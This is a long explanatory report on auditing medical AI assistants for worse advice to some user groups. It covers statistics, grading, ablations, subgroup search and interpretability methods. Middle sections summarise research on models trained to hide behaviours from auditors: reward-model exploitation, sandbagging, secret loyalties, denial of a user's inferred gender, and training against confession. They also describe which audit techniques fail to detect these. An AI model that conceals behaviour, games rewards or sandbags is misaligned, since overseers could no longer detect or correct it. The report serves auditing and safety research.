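The auditor starts with cases in which the caller's group should make no difference to the advice. Clinicians need to confirm this, preferably before anyone has seen the model's answers, but they may not agree. In Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, health equity specialists were more likely than physicians to think that two versions of a question deserved different answers. Clinicians' time is also scarce. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), who built a tool for auditing clinical agents in *Instability Floors*, found one geriatrician to review their four draft definitions of acceptable care. Two of the definitions were outside her specialty, and the researchers still treat all four as unconfirmed.

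The cases must also allow the model's answer to vary. In a pilot for the pain study, the vignettes included the patient's own rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models repeated that number every time, so they could not have shown a gap, and the researchers removed the ratings. Textbook cases can hide a gap in the same way, as they did in the study of eating disorders. McCalla and colleagues made their vague cases by weakening the symptoms, adding signs of other illnesses and leaving information out. An audit that used only vague cases would overstate the gap that ordinary callers face, so it helps to include both textbook and vague cases and report their results separately.

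Next, the auditor writes the matched versions, using cues that real callers send. Small mistakes in this step can look like discrimination. In a side experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants. But the two groups had different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 once the researchers adjusted for this. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a model change its answer on controlled drugs in three of four cases when the patient was a Black woman on Medicaid. They then found that the comparison patient's prompt had been reworded. A third version with an irrelevant change, such as a different hobby or an unusual word, helps show how much the answers vary when any detail changes.

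The auditor then runs every version several times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave one clinical agent the same 16 cases ten times each. Two runs of the same case differed 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for whether to send the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off the randomness in the replies eliminated the differences in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but runs of a model on a commercial service still differed 2.3% of the time. If the released assistant answers with some randomness, an audit without it would also be testing a different product.

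This makes a simple count of changed answers misleading. If the assistant refers an urgent caller with probability p in the comparison version and q in the G version, the two answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals the rate at which two runs of the same version differ, averaged over the two versions, plus (p − q)². If p is 0.90 and q is 0.82 in every case, the answers differ in 24.4% of pairs, but the gap between p and q contributes only 0.6 percentage points of that. The direction of the changes is much more informative. The comparison caller alone gets the right answer in 16.2% of pairs, and the G caller alone does in 8.2%.

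Running the same cases again is no substitute for adding new ones. The pain study ran some models on only six vignettes. Even if all six had shown a gap in the same direction, chance alone would produce that result 2 times in 64, or about 3%, no matter how many times the researchers ran each vignette.

The grader should not know which version of the prompt produced each answer. The auditor then compares the grades within each pair. If a gap appears, the auditor repeats the test on fresh cases, because a gap found after looking in many places is likely to be partly luck.

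### McNemar's test

Each pair of graded answers has one of four results. In the running example, the shares might be as follows:

| | G caller gets the right answer | G caller gets the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison caller gets the right answer** | 80% | 10% |
| **Comparison caller gets the wrong answer** | 2% | 8% |

The assistant refers 80 + 10 = 90% of comparison callers and 80 + 2 = 82% of G callers. In 88% of pairs, both callers get an equally good answer, so these pairs don't show which group does worse. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the other 12%, the discordant pairs. If the group makes no difference, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss. Bertrand and Mullainathan's comparison of 111 ads with 46 follows the same logic.

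With 145 pairs, the auditor should expect about 15 in which only the comparison caller gets the right answer and 3 in which only the G caller does. Eighteen flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time.

An audit can still miss a real gap through bad luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size they expect, which they call 80% power. The number of pairs they need is approximately

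n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g²

where d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap. With d = 0.12 and g = 0.08, this gives 145 pairs. Statistical software can do the calculation, and Stata's *power pairedproportions* is one example. If the auditor compared two separate samples instead, they would need about 290 urgent cases from G and another 290 from everyone else. Smaller gaps need many more pairs. If the split were 6% to 2% instead of 10% to 2%, the audit would need about 390.

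How much pairing reduces the number of cases needed depends on d, which the auditor won't know in advance. The limits in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* put d between 8% and 24.4% for these referral rates, so the audit could need as few as 96 pairs or nearly 300. The upper limit applies when all the inconsistency comes from the model's randomness, as in the example with p and q, and pairing then doesn't reduce the number of cases per group. Running each version several times reduces this noise. The auditor can then compare the two versions' shares of right answers in each case, as the pain study did, instead of using McNemar's test on single answers.

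The choice of statistical test also matters a little. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the mid-p version of the McNemar test needs at most about three more pairs than the standard version, while the traditional exact version is noticeably less likely to detect a gap.

### Many groups and many topics

An auditor who tests 100 groups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group is then tested at the 0.05% level, and the audit needs about 350 pairs per group instead of 145, or around 35,000 pairs in total.

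Bonferroni is designed to avoid even one false alarm. An auditor who plans to check every finding on fresh cases can tolerate a few, and may prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real difference.) With 100 tests and a 5% limit, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.0005, and reports the first k groups. If ten groups have p-values of 0.004, the auditor would report all ten with this method but none with Bonferroni.

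The result also depends on which comparisons the auditor corrects for together. No gap in the pain study remained statistically significant after a correction across all its comparisons, but six did when the researchers corrected separately for each set of seven comparisons within one model and one type of question. All six favoured Black patients over white men. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Someone auditing a product built on that model would have good reason to investigate, even though the gap means little in a survey of 17 models.

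Results close to a threshold need particular caution. In the same study, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two runs of the analysis on the same data, because the test used random numbers and adding another model changed which ones it drew.

A gap that affects only some illnesses is much harder to find. Suppose the assistant gives G worse advice in only one of 20 topics, such as chest pain. In that topic, the comparison caller gets better advice in 10% of pairs and the G caller in 2%, as before. In the other 19, ordinary inconsistency gives each caller better advice in 2% of pairs. Across all topics, the comparison caller gets better advice in 2.4% of pairs and the G caller in 2%, so the gap is 0.4 points. A general audit would need about 21,600 pairs to detect it.

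Testing each topic separately is far more efficient. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the auditor needs about 277 pairs per topic, or roughly 5,500 in total, and the results also show which topics are affected. But the auditor has to choose the topics beforehand, and they have to roughly match the ones where the model discriminates. If the audit grouped chest pain with several other complaints under one topic, the gap would be diluted again.

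Testing 100 groups on 20 topics would take 2,000 tests with about 475 pairs each, or 950,000 pairs. A model could produce the answers, but there would be too many for a team of clinicians to grade, so an audit this broad needs to narrow the search first.

### When an audit finds no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the groups get equal advice. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka made 4,659 exam questions by changing the patient's gender, race or age in ways that left the right answer the same. A small Mistral model showed accuracy gaps of less than 4 points, none significant. They conclude that such models can remain stable across groups, and note that the gaps were below the 5.7 points their test could reliably detect. The test could therefore easily have missed a real gap of 4 points.

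An auditor needs an *equivalence test* to support a claim of equality. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap they would accept, and then estimates the gap between the groups with a 90% confidence interval. They can call the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. An audit with too little data fails the test because its interval is too wide.

Suppose the assistant is even-handed, but random inconsistency makes 2% of pairs come out worse for G and another 2% come out better. The auditor would need about 380 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap larger than 3 points, and about 3,400 to rule out one larger than 1 point. Choosing the right margin is not a statistical question. A gap of 3 points would mean three more missed emergencies for every 100 urgent callers in G.

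The data from the pain study support a strong claim about pain ratings but a weak one about opioid offers. On the 50 cases written by a clinical expert, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Only 170 of 238 differences in how often an opioid was offered were equivalent to zero within 5 percentage points. Some of those 170 are also less reassuring than they seem, because 9 of the 17 model configurations offered the comparison patient an opioid at least 95% of the time and so could hardly offer one to other patients more often.

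An auditor can also add a gap of known size to the data and check whether the analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran moved one group by half a position in the triage rankings, their method estimated a gap of 0.48 positions. When they added a gap of 0.10, it estimated 0.08, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant, though the triage results were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

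### Grading the answers

These calculations assume that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That is easy if the assistant chooses from a list of urgency levels, or if the auditor uses exam questions like Ahmed and Sadka's, where the right option stays the same. Ahmed and Sadka checked their questions by hand and found that more than 95% kept their meaning and correct answer. But callers ask open-ended questions, and grading free-text answers takes judgement.

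Pfohl and colleagues at Google wrote grading instructions for finding bias and tried them on Med-PaLM 2, the company's medical model. Raters could assess one answer alone, compare two sources' answers to the same question, or compare the answers to two questions that differed only in the person's identity or circumstances. The instructions covered six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, inaccuracy for some groups and unequal withholding of information. On one set of handwritten pairs, physicians reported bias in 12.7% and equity specialists in 18.3%.

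The raters missed some clear errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged it. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended the old kidney formula that adjusts for race. Agreement between raters was modest on one measure and poor on another. For the gap in the running example, a narrower question to clinicians would probably work better, such as whether the answer told the caller to go to hospital today. They should grade each answer on its own, with any mention of the group removed.

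A large audit will probably need an AI grader for most answers. In *MIRA* (2026), a medical benchmark in two languages, an AI grader matched human scores exactly 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the measure. The two 100% results are weaker evidence of reliability than they look, because nearly all the answers had the same score on those measures.

Even unbiased grading errors increase the number of pairs an audit needs. If a grader misgrades a random 10% of answers, the measured gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4 and the number of discordant pairs more than doubles. The audit then needs about 490 pairs instead of 145.

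A biased grader is worse, because more data won't correct its bias. An AI grader could react to a name or dialect in the text it receives, as CrowdStrike's may have done. It might mark down good answers to one group, or accept bad ones because it shares the assistant's assumption that the group's symptoms are less urgent. The auditor can replace the caller's message with a neutral summary of the case before grading. The auditor can also test the grader with paired prompts, giving it the same answer twice with different cues. Clinicians should still check a sample from each group, including answers that the AI grader passed.

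### Finding where the gap comes from

Once a gap reappears on fresh cases, the auditor can rerun the same pairs, removing or replacing one part of the assistant at a time.

| Change to the assistant | Likely source if the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Remove the system prompt | An instruction that affects G more than others |
| Clear the memory | Stored notes about the caller |
| Turn off document search | Worse or older documents for G |
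| Remove the cue from the message | The model's reaction to that cue |
| Use the base model, without the company's fine-tuning | The company's own training examples or ratings |

Two parts can also produce a gap together. An instruction to avoid needless hospital visits might do no harm until the model receives a message in a style it associates with exaggeration. Removing either the instruction or the style would close the gap, so the auditor should also add the parts back to the base model one at a time to see which can cause the gap alone.

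If a gap is significant with the system prompt but not without it, it hasn't necessarily shrunk, because the second test may have missed it. The auditor needs to subtract one gap from the other, case by case. The pain study did this for models with their reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on made DeepSeek offer opioids 9 to 13 points less often overall, but only one of the changes in its gaps between groups remained significant after correction. Such comparisons need many cases. If removing the system prompt cut the running example's gap from 8 points to 4, the auditor would need more than 900 cases to show it, assuming the random variation in the two setups is unrelated.

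Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested the removal of identity cues on three models. Their system looks for statements such as "I am a senior citizen", asks a model whether each one matters to the answer, and deletes those that don't. This reduced the variation in performance between 18 identities by 57% to 89%, depending on the benchmark. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity reduced the variation by only 10% or 11% on two benchmarks and increased it by 32% on a test of harmful requests.

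The auditor can also get a baseline by running the prompt without any identity cue. This can show whether the assistant gives G worse advice than an unidentified caller or gives the comparison group better advice. But it only works for cues the auditor can delete. Dialect and phrasing run through the whole message, so the auditor has to rewrite it, which may change or invent medical details.

Outside auditors can usually clear the memory by opening a new account, but they need the company's help to remove the system prompt. They can test the base model only if its developer has released it or offers access. If the base model already shows the gap, the company inherited it, and someone would have to examine how the developer trained the model to learn why.

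## Can auditors find the behaviour without knowing which group to test?

An auditor has to know which group to test before running a paired-prompt audit, because they have to choose which cue to swap. Someone who suspects that an assistant gives worse advice to some users, but doesn't know which ones, can't start the audit.

A patients' organisation whose members complain about an assistant knows the group but perhaps not the harm, so it might compare answers for urgency, tone, refusals and length. An auditor with no complaint to follow may know neither. In the medical case, the group is unknown, but the harm is fairly easy to guess because it will be some form of worse advice. This helps, because the auditor can score every answer and look for users whose scores drop.

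The AI auditors in *Distill to Detect* (2026) similarly knew to look for a hidden preference, but not what it was for. A session counted as a success only if the final report named the thing preferred, such as owls or Fanta, so a report that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. A hospital would need the same precision, because it can't protect the affected group without knowing which group it is.

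### Auditing games

Researchers test auditors with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. The best-known game is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The test model aimed for high scores from a *reward model*, a program that imitates human ratings and scores a model's answers during training. The test model exploited the reward model's mistakes, including some that it had not been trained to exploit.

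Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and three identified the objective. The team that failed could only send prompts and read the answers, while the other three could also examine the model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately performed badly. A medical assistant that deliberately gave worse advice to only one group of users should be even harder to detect.

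A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers therefore also use *investigator agents*, AI models that question another model and report possible problems. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave such an agent the game by Marks and colleagues. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to keep pursuing its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. An agent looking for a badly served group could have the same problem, for instance if it repeatedly tested race and sex but never tried dialect.

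### AuditBench

The largest comparison of auditing tools is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It uses 56 test models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, like constant flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others, like a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular setting. Four models learned each behaviour, two from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair was also trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour.

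The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the test model, and in most setups it had one extra tool. The researchers ran each of the 13 setups 16 times on every test model, for a total of 11,648 investigations. At the end of each run, the investigator submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
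|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Batches of replies whose first words the auditing side chose | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages written by the test model | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text that the test model continued | 58.0% |

In the last three setups, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator received all the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, and it often used them only a few times before going back to ordinary questions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the number and variety of prompts.

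A tool could also distract the investigator. With Petri's transcripts, it recognised in only 37 of 64 runs that a model withholds information to protect animals, down from 60 with chat alone, because it relied on the transcripts and explored less. The transcripts helped it recognise a model that gives in to users who are wrong, with successes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17.

Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. It averaged 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On models that had learned from documents, the best tool's success rate was only slightly lower after the stronger training (82.6%) than after the weaker training (86.6%). Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations.

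The accidental gaps described earlier probably resemble these harder models. An assistant that copied the decisions of biased triage nurses would have learned the bias from examples, even if no document in its training data described it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

The test was also easier than a real audit in other ways. The investigator knew that its target had a planted behaviour, and it could still succeed if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real auditor with ten suspicions would have to test them all, and there might be nothing wrong with the assistant. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

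### When one kind of user gets different treatment

The AuditBench behaviour closest to the medical case is *contextual optimism*. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which reuses some of the AuditBench behaviours, gives the exact rule. If a user claims to do AI safety research at Anthropic, the model gives only positive feedback on their ideas and is optimistic about the future of AI. It responds normally to everyone else.

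The investigator rarely found the favouritism through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic and so usually saw normal behaviour. It succeeded with a tool that made the test model write the user's side of the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the model, which had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, produced messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and saw the favouritism. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and in all 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the weaker training against confession, so the two with stronger training may be harder to catch.

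This is encouraging, because the investigator discovered a group nobody had told it about. But the technique reveals which users stood out in the training data. If G gets worse advice because the training data contains few people like them, a model asked to write patients' messages will seldom write one from G. The technique is more promising for a planted behaviour, or for a fine-tuning set in which one group appears often and receives poor answers.

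Contextual optimism is also easy to recognise once the right user appears. If a researcher describes a bad idea and gets lavish praise, that single reply provides most of the evidence. In the running example, by contrast, an investigator that guessed G correctly and tried ten emergencies would see about two missed referrals on average, compared with one for other callers, and would probably move on to another idea. Even testing 100 emergencies for each group would fail to detect the gap more often than not.

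Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box auditors never detected a narrow loyalty planted in a model unless they knew whom it served, and mostly missed it even then.

### Models that hide what they have learned about the user

Auditors can also look for what a model has inferred about the user. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to answer as if every user were a woman, and another as if every user were a man. If a user asked how much iron they needed, the first version suggested 18 milligrams a day and the second 8, the usual recommendations for women under 50 and for men. Both versions denied knowing the user's gender.

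The auditor, an even smaller model, was told that the secret was the user's gender and had to guess which one. It was right 51.8% of the time, barely better than chance, when it saw only the answers to everyday questions, such as how to sit at a desk. Asking directly didn't help either, because the models usually refused to reveal it.

Two tricks worked very well. In the first, the auditor supplied the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completed the sentence. This raised the auditor's accuracy to 95%. In the second, the same trick that exposed contextual optimism, the model had to write the user's next message in a conversation about the secret, and the auditor was right 98% of the time. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

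The choice of question also matters. Gender rarely affects advice about posture, so those answers revealed little about which gender the assistant had assumed. An auditor who asked how much iron to take, without mentioning a gender, could have inferred the assumed gender from the recommended dose. This suggests that a medical audit should include questions whose proper answer depends on sex, age or ancestry, but leave that detail out. If the assistant answers as though it had been given the detail, it is making assumptions about who is asking.

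The result is less useful for finding an unknown group than the high percentages suggest. The auditor knew which attribute to ask about and had only two options to choose between. Each model had also learned one gender in training and applied it to everybody, rather than inferring it from what the user typed. A medical assistant would have to infer the group for each user, and might never do so explicitly. OLMo, for instance, never guessed that a user was Black from dialect alone, yet dialect still changed its advice, so asking it directly about the user's race would have revealed little.

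Access is also an obstacle. A member of the public using a health app usually can't write the beginning of its replies or make it generate the user's messages. The company could do both. So could anyone who had downloaded the underlying model, but they would be testing it without the company's system prompt and memory.

### Searching through many kinds of user

An auditor who can score the advice can search for the affected group without relying on the model to disclose it. They can have another model write hundreds of user descriptions that vary in age, job, dialect, family, income and anything else an assistant might receive. The auditor pairs each description with the same kinds of medical cases and ranks the descriptions by how often the assistant gets the answer right. They can then test new descriptions that resemble the lowest-ranked ones.

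Searches of this type can find rare behaviours. *WeirdChat* (2026), by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, used a large search of this kind, generating new prompts from successful ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), by Kane, Jiao and colleagues, reports that this search found prompts that made a Qwen model claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

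One reply is enough to reveal a false claim about running code and show that a search is getting closer, but a lower referral rate only shows up over many replies. If the search tries each user description on only a few cases, chance will mostly determine which descriptions look promising, and the next round of descriptions will resemble users who happened to get fewer referrals.

Suppose an auditor tries 200 descriptions, with 100 emergencies each, on an assistant that refers 90% of urgent callers whoever they are. The lowest rate for any description will be about 81% by chance alone. The probability that at least one description will score 82% or lower, the rate for G in the running example, is 87%. The auditor would seem to have found a badly treated group when there was none.

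Testing on new cases solves this problem. A description that scored badly through bad luck should return to about 90%, while a real G would stay near 82%. The original cases can't confirm the result, because the auditor picked the description for its poor score on them. Even if the group is real, that score probably exaggerates the gap. It is best to set aside the confirmation cases before the search starts. If the auditor keeps searching after a failed confirmation and reuses these cases, they gradually become part of the search.

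The search can take far fewer answers than testing every description thoroughly. Suppose one of the 200 descriptions matches G. The auditor sends 100 emergencies with each description, keeps the 20 descriptions with the lowest scores, and runs a paired-prompt audit on each of those with new cases. The description matching G would make the shortlist more than 80% of the time. If it did, an audit with about 277 pairs per description would have an 80% chance of confirming the gap. The whole search would therefore succeed about two times in three and need roughly 31,000 answers. Fully auditing all 200 descriptions would succeed 80% of the time but take about 150,000 answers.

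After confirming that the assistant does worse for a user with a particular description, the auditor still has to identify the group it treats worse. If the user is a retired miner who writes in Welsh-accented English and lives alone, the cause could be any one of those details or a combination, so the auditor has to change them one at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues told their investigator to do something similar, comparing a suspected trigger with a close variant, an unrelated example from the same category and a neutral version.

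### Statistical search for the worst-served subgroup

The auditor can also design the test so that a program can search the results for subgroups. They give each case a random value for every attribute, such as sex, age band, ethnic group, income and insurance, instead of writing whole characters. The program then looks for the attributes, or combinations of them, that go with the most wrong answers. Because the values are random, harder cases can make an attribute look harmful only by chance.

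This makes better use of the data than testing each kind of patient separately. With the 720 kinds described earlier, 10,000 urgent cases would include only about 14 of each kind. But every case counts towards several broader groups. There are 175 groups defined by one or two of the five attributes, and even the smallest would have about 333 cases. If the referral rate in one of these groups was 8 percentage points lower than elsewhere, the auditor would have about an 80% chance of detecting it after a Bonferroni correction for all 175 groups.

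A common search method, the *decision tree*, splits the cases by whichever single attribute best separates right answers from wrong ones, then splits each part again. It could fail on the earlier example in which women in group A and men in group B did badly. Neither sex nor ethnic group makes any difference alone, so splitting by either one first would not separate right answers from wrong ones. A search that checks pairs of attributes directly would find this pattern, but it could miss a pattern that depends on three attributes for the same reason.

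The auditor also has to decide what counts as the "largest" gap. Ranking by the size of the gap favours tiny groups, because chance produces the most extreme results in them. Kearns and colleagues, who named fairness gerrymandering, multiply the gap by the group's share of the population. In the running example, G makes up 5% of users and its referral rate is 7.6 points below the overall rate, so it scores 0.38. A group of 0.2% with a rate 30 points below the overall rate would score only 0.06. This ranking makes sense for finding the gap that harms the most people, but it ranks the worst-treated people lower. An auditor could reasonably use both rankings, as long as they test all the leading groups on new cases.

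No program can find a group by an attribute that the data doesn't record, such as writing style. The auditor can add properties of the message to the data, such as its length, spelling, formality and readability. But someone still has to think of the right property, and Kane and colleagues note that audits in general are limited to the scenarios an auditor can anticipate.

### What researchers have tried on medical advice

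Several medical studies have covered long lists of groups. Omar and colleagues tested each emergency case with 32 patient backgrounds, and Kondrup and Imouza used 84 patient profiles. The researchers chose the groups in advance, so they could find which of those groups fared worst but could not identify a group they had left out.

Pan, Jian and colleagues came closer to an automated search with their AI attacker, which showed that such a search can alter medical answers. But the attacker chose a new change for each case, so its successes don't show that a particular group gets worse advice. To show that, an auditor would need to apply the same change to new cases and check whether the answers got worse on average.

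Investigators in the auditing games had to discover something unknown, but none of AuditBench's 14 behaviours concerns the quality of medical advice for different patients. Cywiński and colleagues used health questions, but with only one gender for each model. Success at these games is therefore weak evidence that the same investigator could find an 8-point gap in triage.

A more direct test would give auditors several medical assistants, some that give one group worse advice by a known amount and some that treat all groups equally, and tell them only that the advice might be worse for some users. The researchers could then count how many groups the auditors correctly identified and how many they wrongly reported as mistreated. They could also vary the size of the gap, since a method that detects an assistant refusing to help in half of G's emergencies may be useless when the rates are 82%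 and 90%.

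## What can the model's internals and training data reveal?

In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the one that couldn't examine the model's weights or training data. A company that builds its own medical assistant usually has the weights, and so does anyone who has downloaded the underlying model. With the weights, an auditor can check whether the model's activations contain information about a caller's group and whether it affects the advice. Two newer methods don't require the auditor to name a group.

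### Reading a caller's group from the activations

A language model processes a message in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every word or part of a word. These numbers are called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about the user from these numbers.

To build a probe, an auditor collects messages from people whose group is known, runs the messages through the model and records the activations at one layer. The probe learns a weight for each activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and predicts "G" if the total is above a threshold. If the probe does clearly better than guessing on new messages, the activations contain information about the group.

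A probe can detect information in a model's internals even if the model doesn't use it. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) gave models requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. Each request had one version with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and one with features more common in men's. A probe on a small Llama model told the two styles apart 98.8% of the time. When the request also asked for a sign-off with a particular name, a probe identified the name's gender 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

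The names had no significant effect on the replies, but the styles did. Emails and job applications were plainer and less formal when the request was in the style associated with women. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers probed Llama but seem to have measured the effect of names on GPT-4. The 98.8% may also simply reflect the probe detecting words like "maybe", because GPT-4 had rewritten the requests to add or remove the features that define the two styles.

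Probes can also detect a group that the text rarely mentions. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. The paper used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into thousands of features that people can try to label. Given one summary from a Black patient and one from a white patient, a single feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B correctly identified the Black patient 72% of the time. The feature responded to the words "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

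### Changing the attribute to see whether the advice changes

To find out whether a model uses such information, the auditor has to alter it inside the model, leave the prompt unchanged and see whether the answer changes. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-7B, a small open model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They replaced the words that revealed the patient's gender in 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety. While the model processed each summary, they copied in activations from the sentence "The patient is Female" or "The patient is Male".

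The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often in the female version. When the researchers altered race in the same way, the rate was 8.25 points higher for Black patients than for white ones. When the prompt stated the group instead, the gaps were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. The close match for gender suggests that the copied activations work much like a stated label. The race result is less certain because it varied a lot across four wordings of the question. The researchers also doubled the strength of the copied activations, which may have given the model a stronger signal than a real prompt would.

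Gender was easier to locate than race, which was spread across more layers and was harder to change. OLMo originally described a woman in 94% of its invented cases of multiple sclerosis. Changing the activations at one point in one middle layer made it describe a man every time.

Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the race-linked feature they had found and asked two Gemma models whether hospital patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The smaller model answered yes 51 percentage points more often, and the larger one 80 points more. Strengthening a feature linked to white patients lowered the smaller model's rate by 1 point and raised the larger model's by 9. Race never appeared as a factor in the models' written reasoning.

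These figures probably overstate the feature's influence in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose how much to strengthen it based partly on how many "yes" answers resulted. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly.

The same approach explained little in more realistic tasks, where the models had to judge from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or whether someone in pain should get medication. In all five tests, how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" differed significantly between Black and white patients. Removing the race features narrowed this gap slightly in two tests and not at all in three. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the gap in four of the five. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be mixed up with clinical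 concepts in such tasks. An auditor who removed the obvious feature and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that race played no part.

Even a very active part of the model may have little influence on the answer. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three models to guess a patient's race from hospital notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama guessed "Asian" for 395 of 537 white patients. The researchers then reversed the effect of selected units in the model. Units linked to explicit racial terms changed the guesses more than units linked to countries and languages, even though the latter were more active in Llama. About 80% of the targeted wrong guesses became correct, though partly because suppressing "Asian" left only two other options. The researchers didn't test whether the change affected diagnosis or treatment.

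Edits that cover the whole model have worked better in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in simple tests. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants. The researchers computed the average activations for each of two groups and found the direction from one average to the other. They then moved all new activations to the midpoint along that direction:

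h′ = h − (h·u − m)u

Here h is the list of activations, u is the direction, h·u measures how far h lies along u, and m is the midpoint. In four open models, this edit brought every gap below 2.5 points. The researchers computed the direction from short invented scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés where the only clue to race was a college's alumni network.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models. Averaging out the information about race reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but the edit could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright.

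An auditor could apply such an edit to the assistant in the running example and resend the urgent messages. If the referral rate in G rose from 82% to 89% while the rate for everyone else stayed at 90%, that would be strong evidence that the model had been using information about the group. If both rates rose, the edit might just have made the model more cautious. If neither changed, the auditor would have learned little, because the model could still be reacting to a writing style that the edit didn't affect.

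### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Probes and edits like these require the auditor to name a group first. *Limited-parameter fine-tuning*, which Kane and colleagues described in November 2026, requires only examples of the suspected behaviour. That suits a medical audit, where the harm is easier to guess than the group. The method relies on the idea that a model with a hidden behaviour needs less training to show it openly than a model without one. It works as follows:

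1. The auditor collects a few hundred open examples of the behaviour, with no sign of the condition that sets it off. For a medical assistant, these could be replies that play down emergencies, whoever the caller is.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on the examples, but allow the training to change only a small random share of the parameters, such as 5%. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.)
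3. At regular intervals, they give the copy new questions, and an AI judge scores how strongly its replies show the behaviour.
4. They repeat the training with no such limit and divide the first score by the second. A score of 60 with the limit and 80 without it gives a ratio of 0.75.
5. They do the same with a control, which can be a similar model that shouldn't have the behaviour or a set of examples of an unrelated behaviour.

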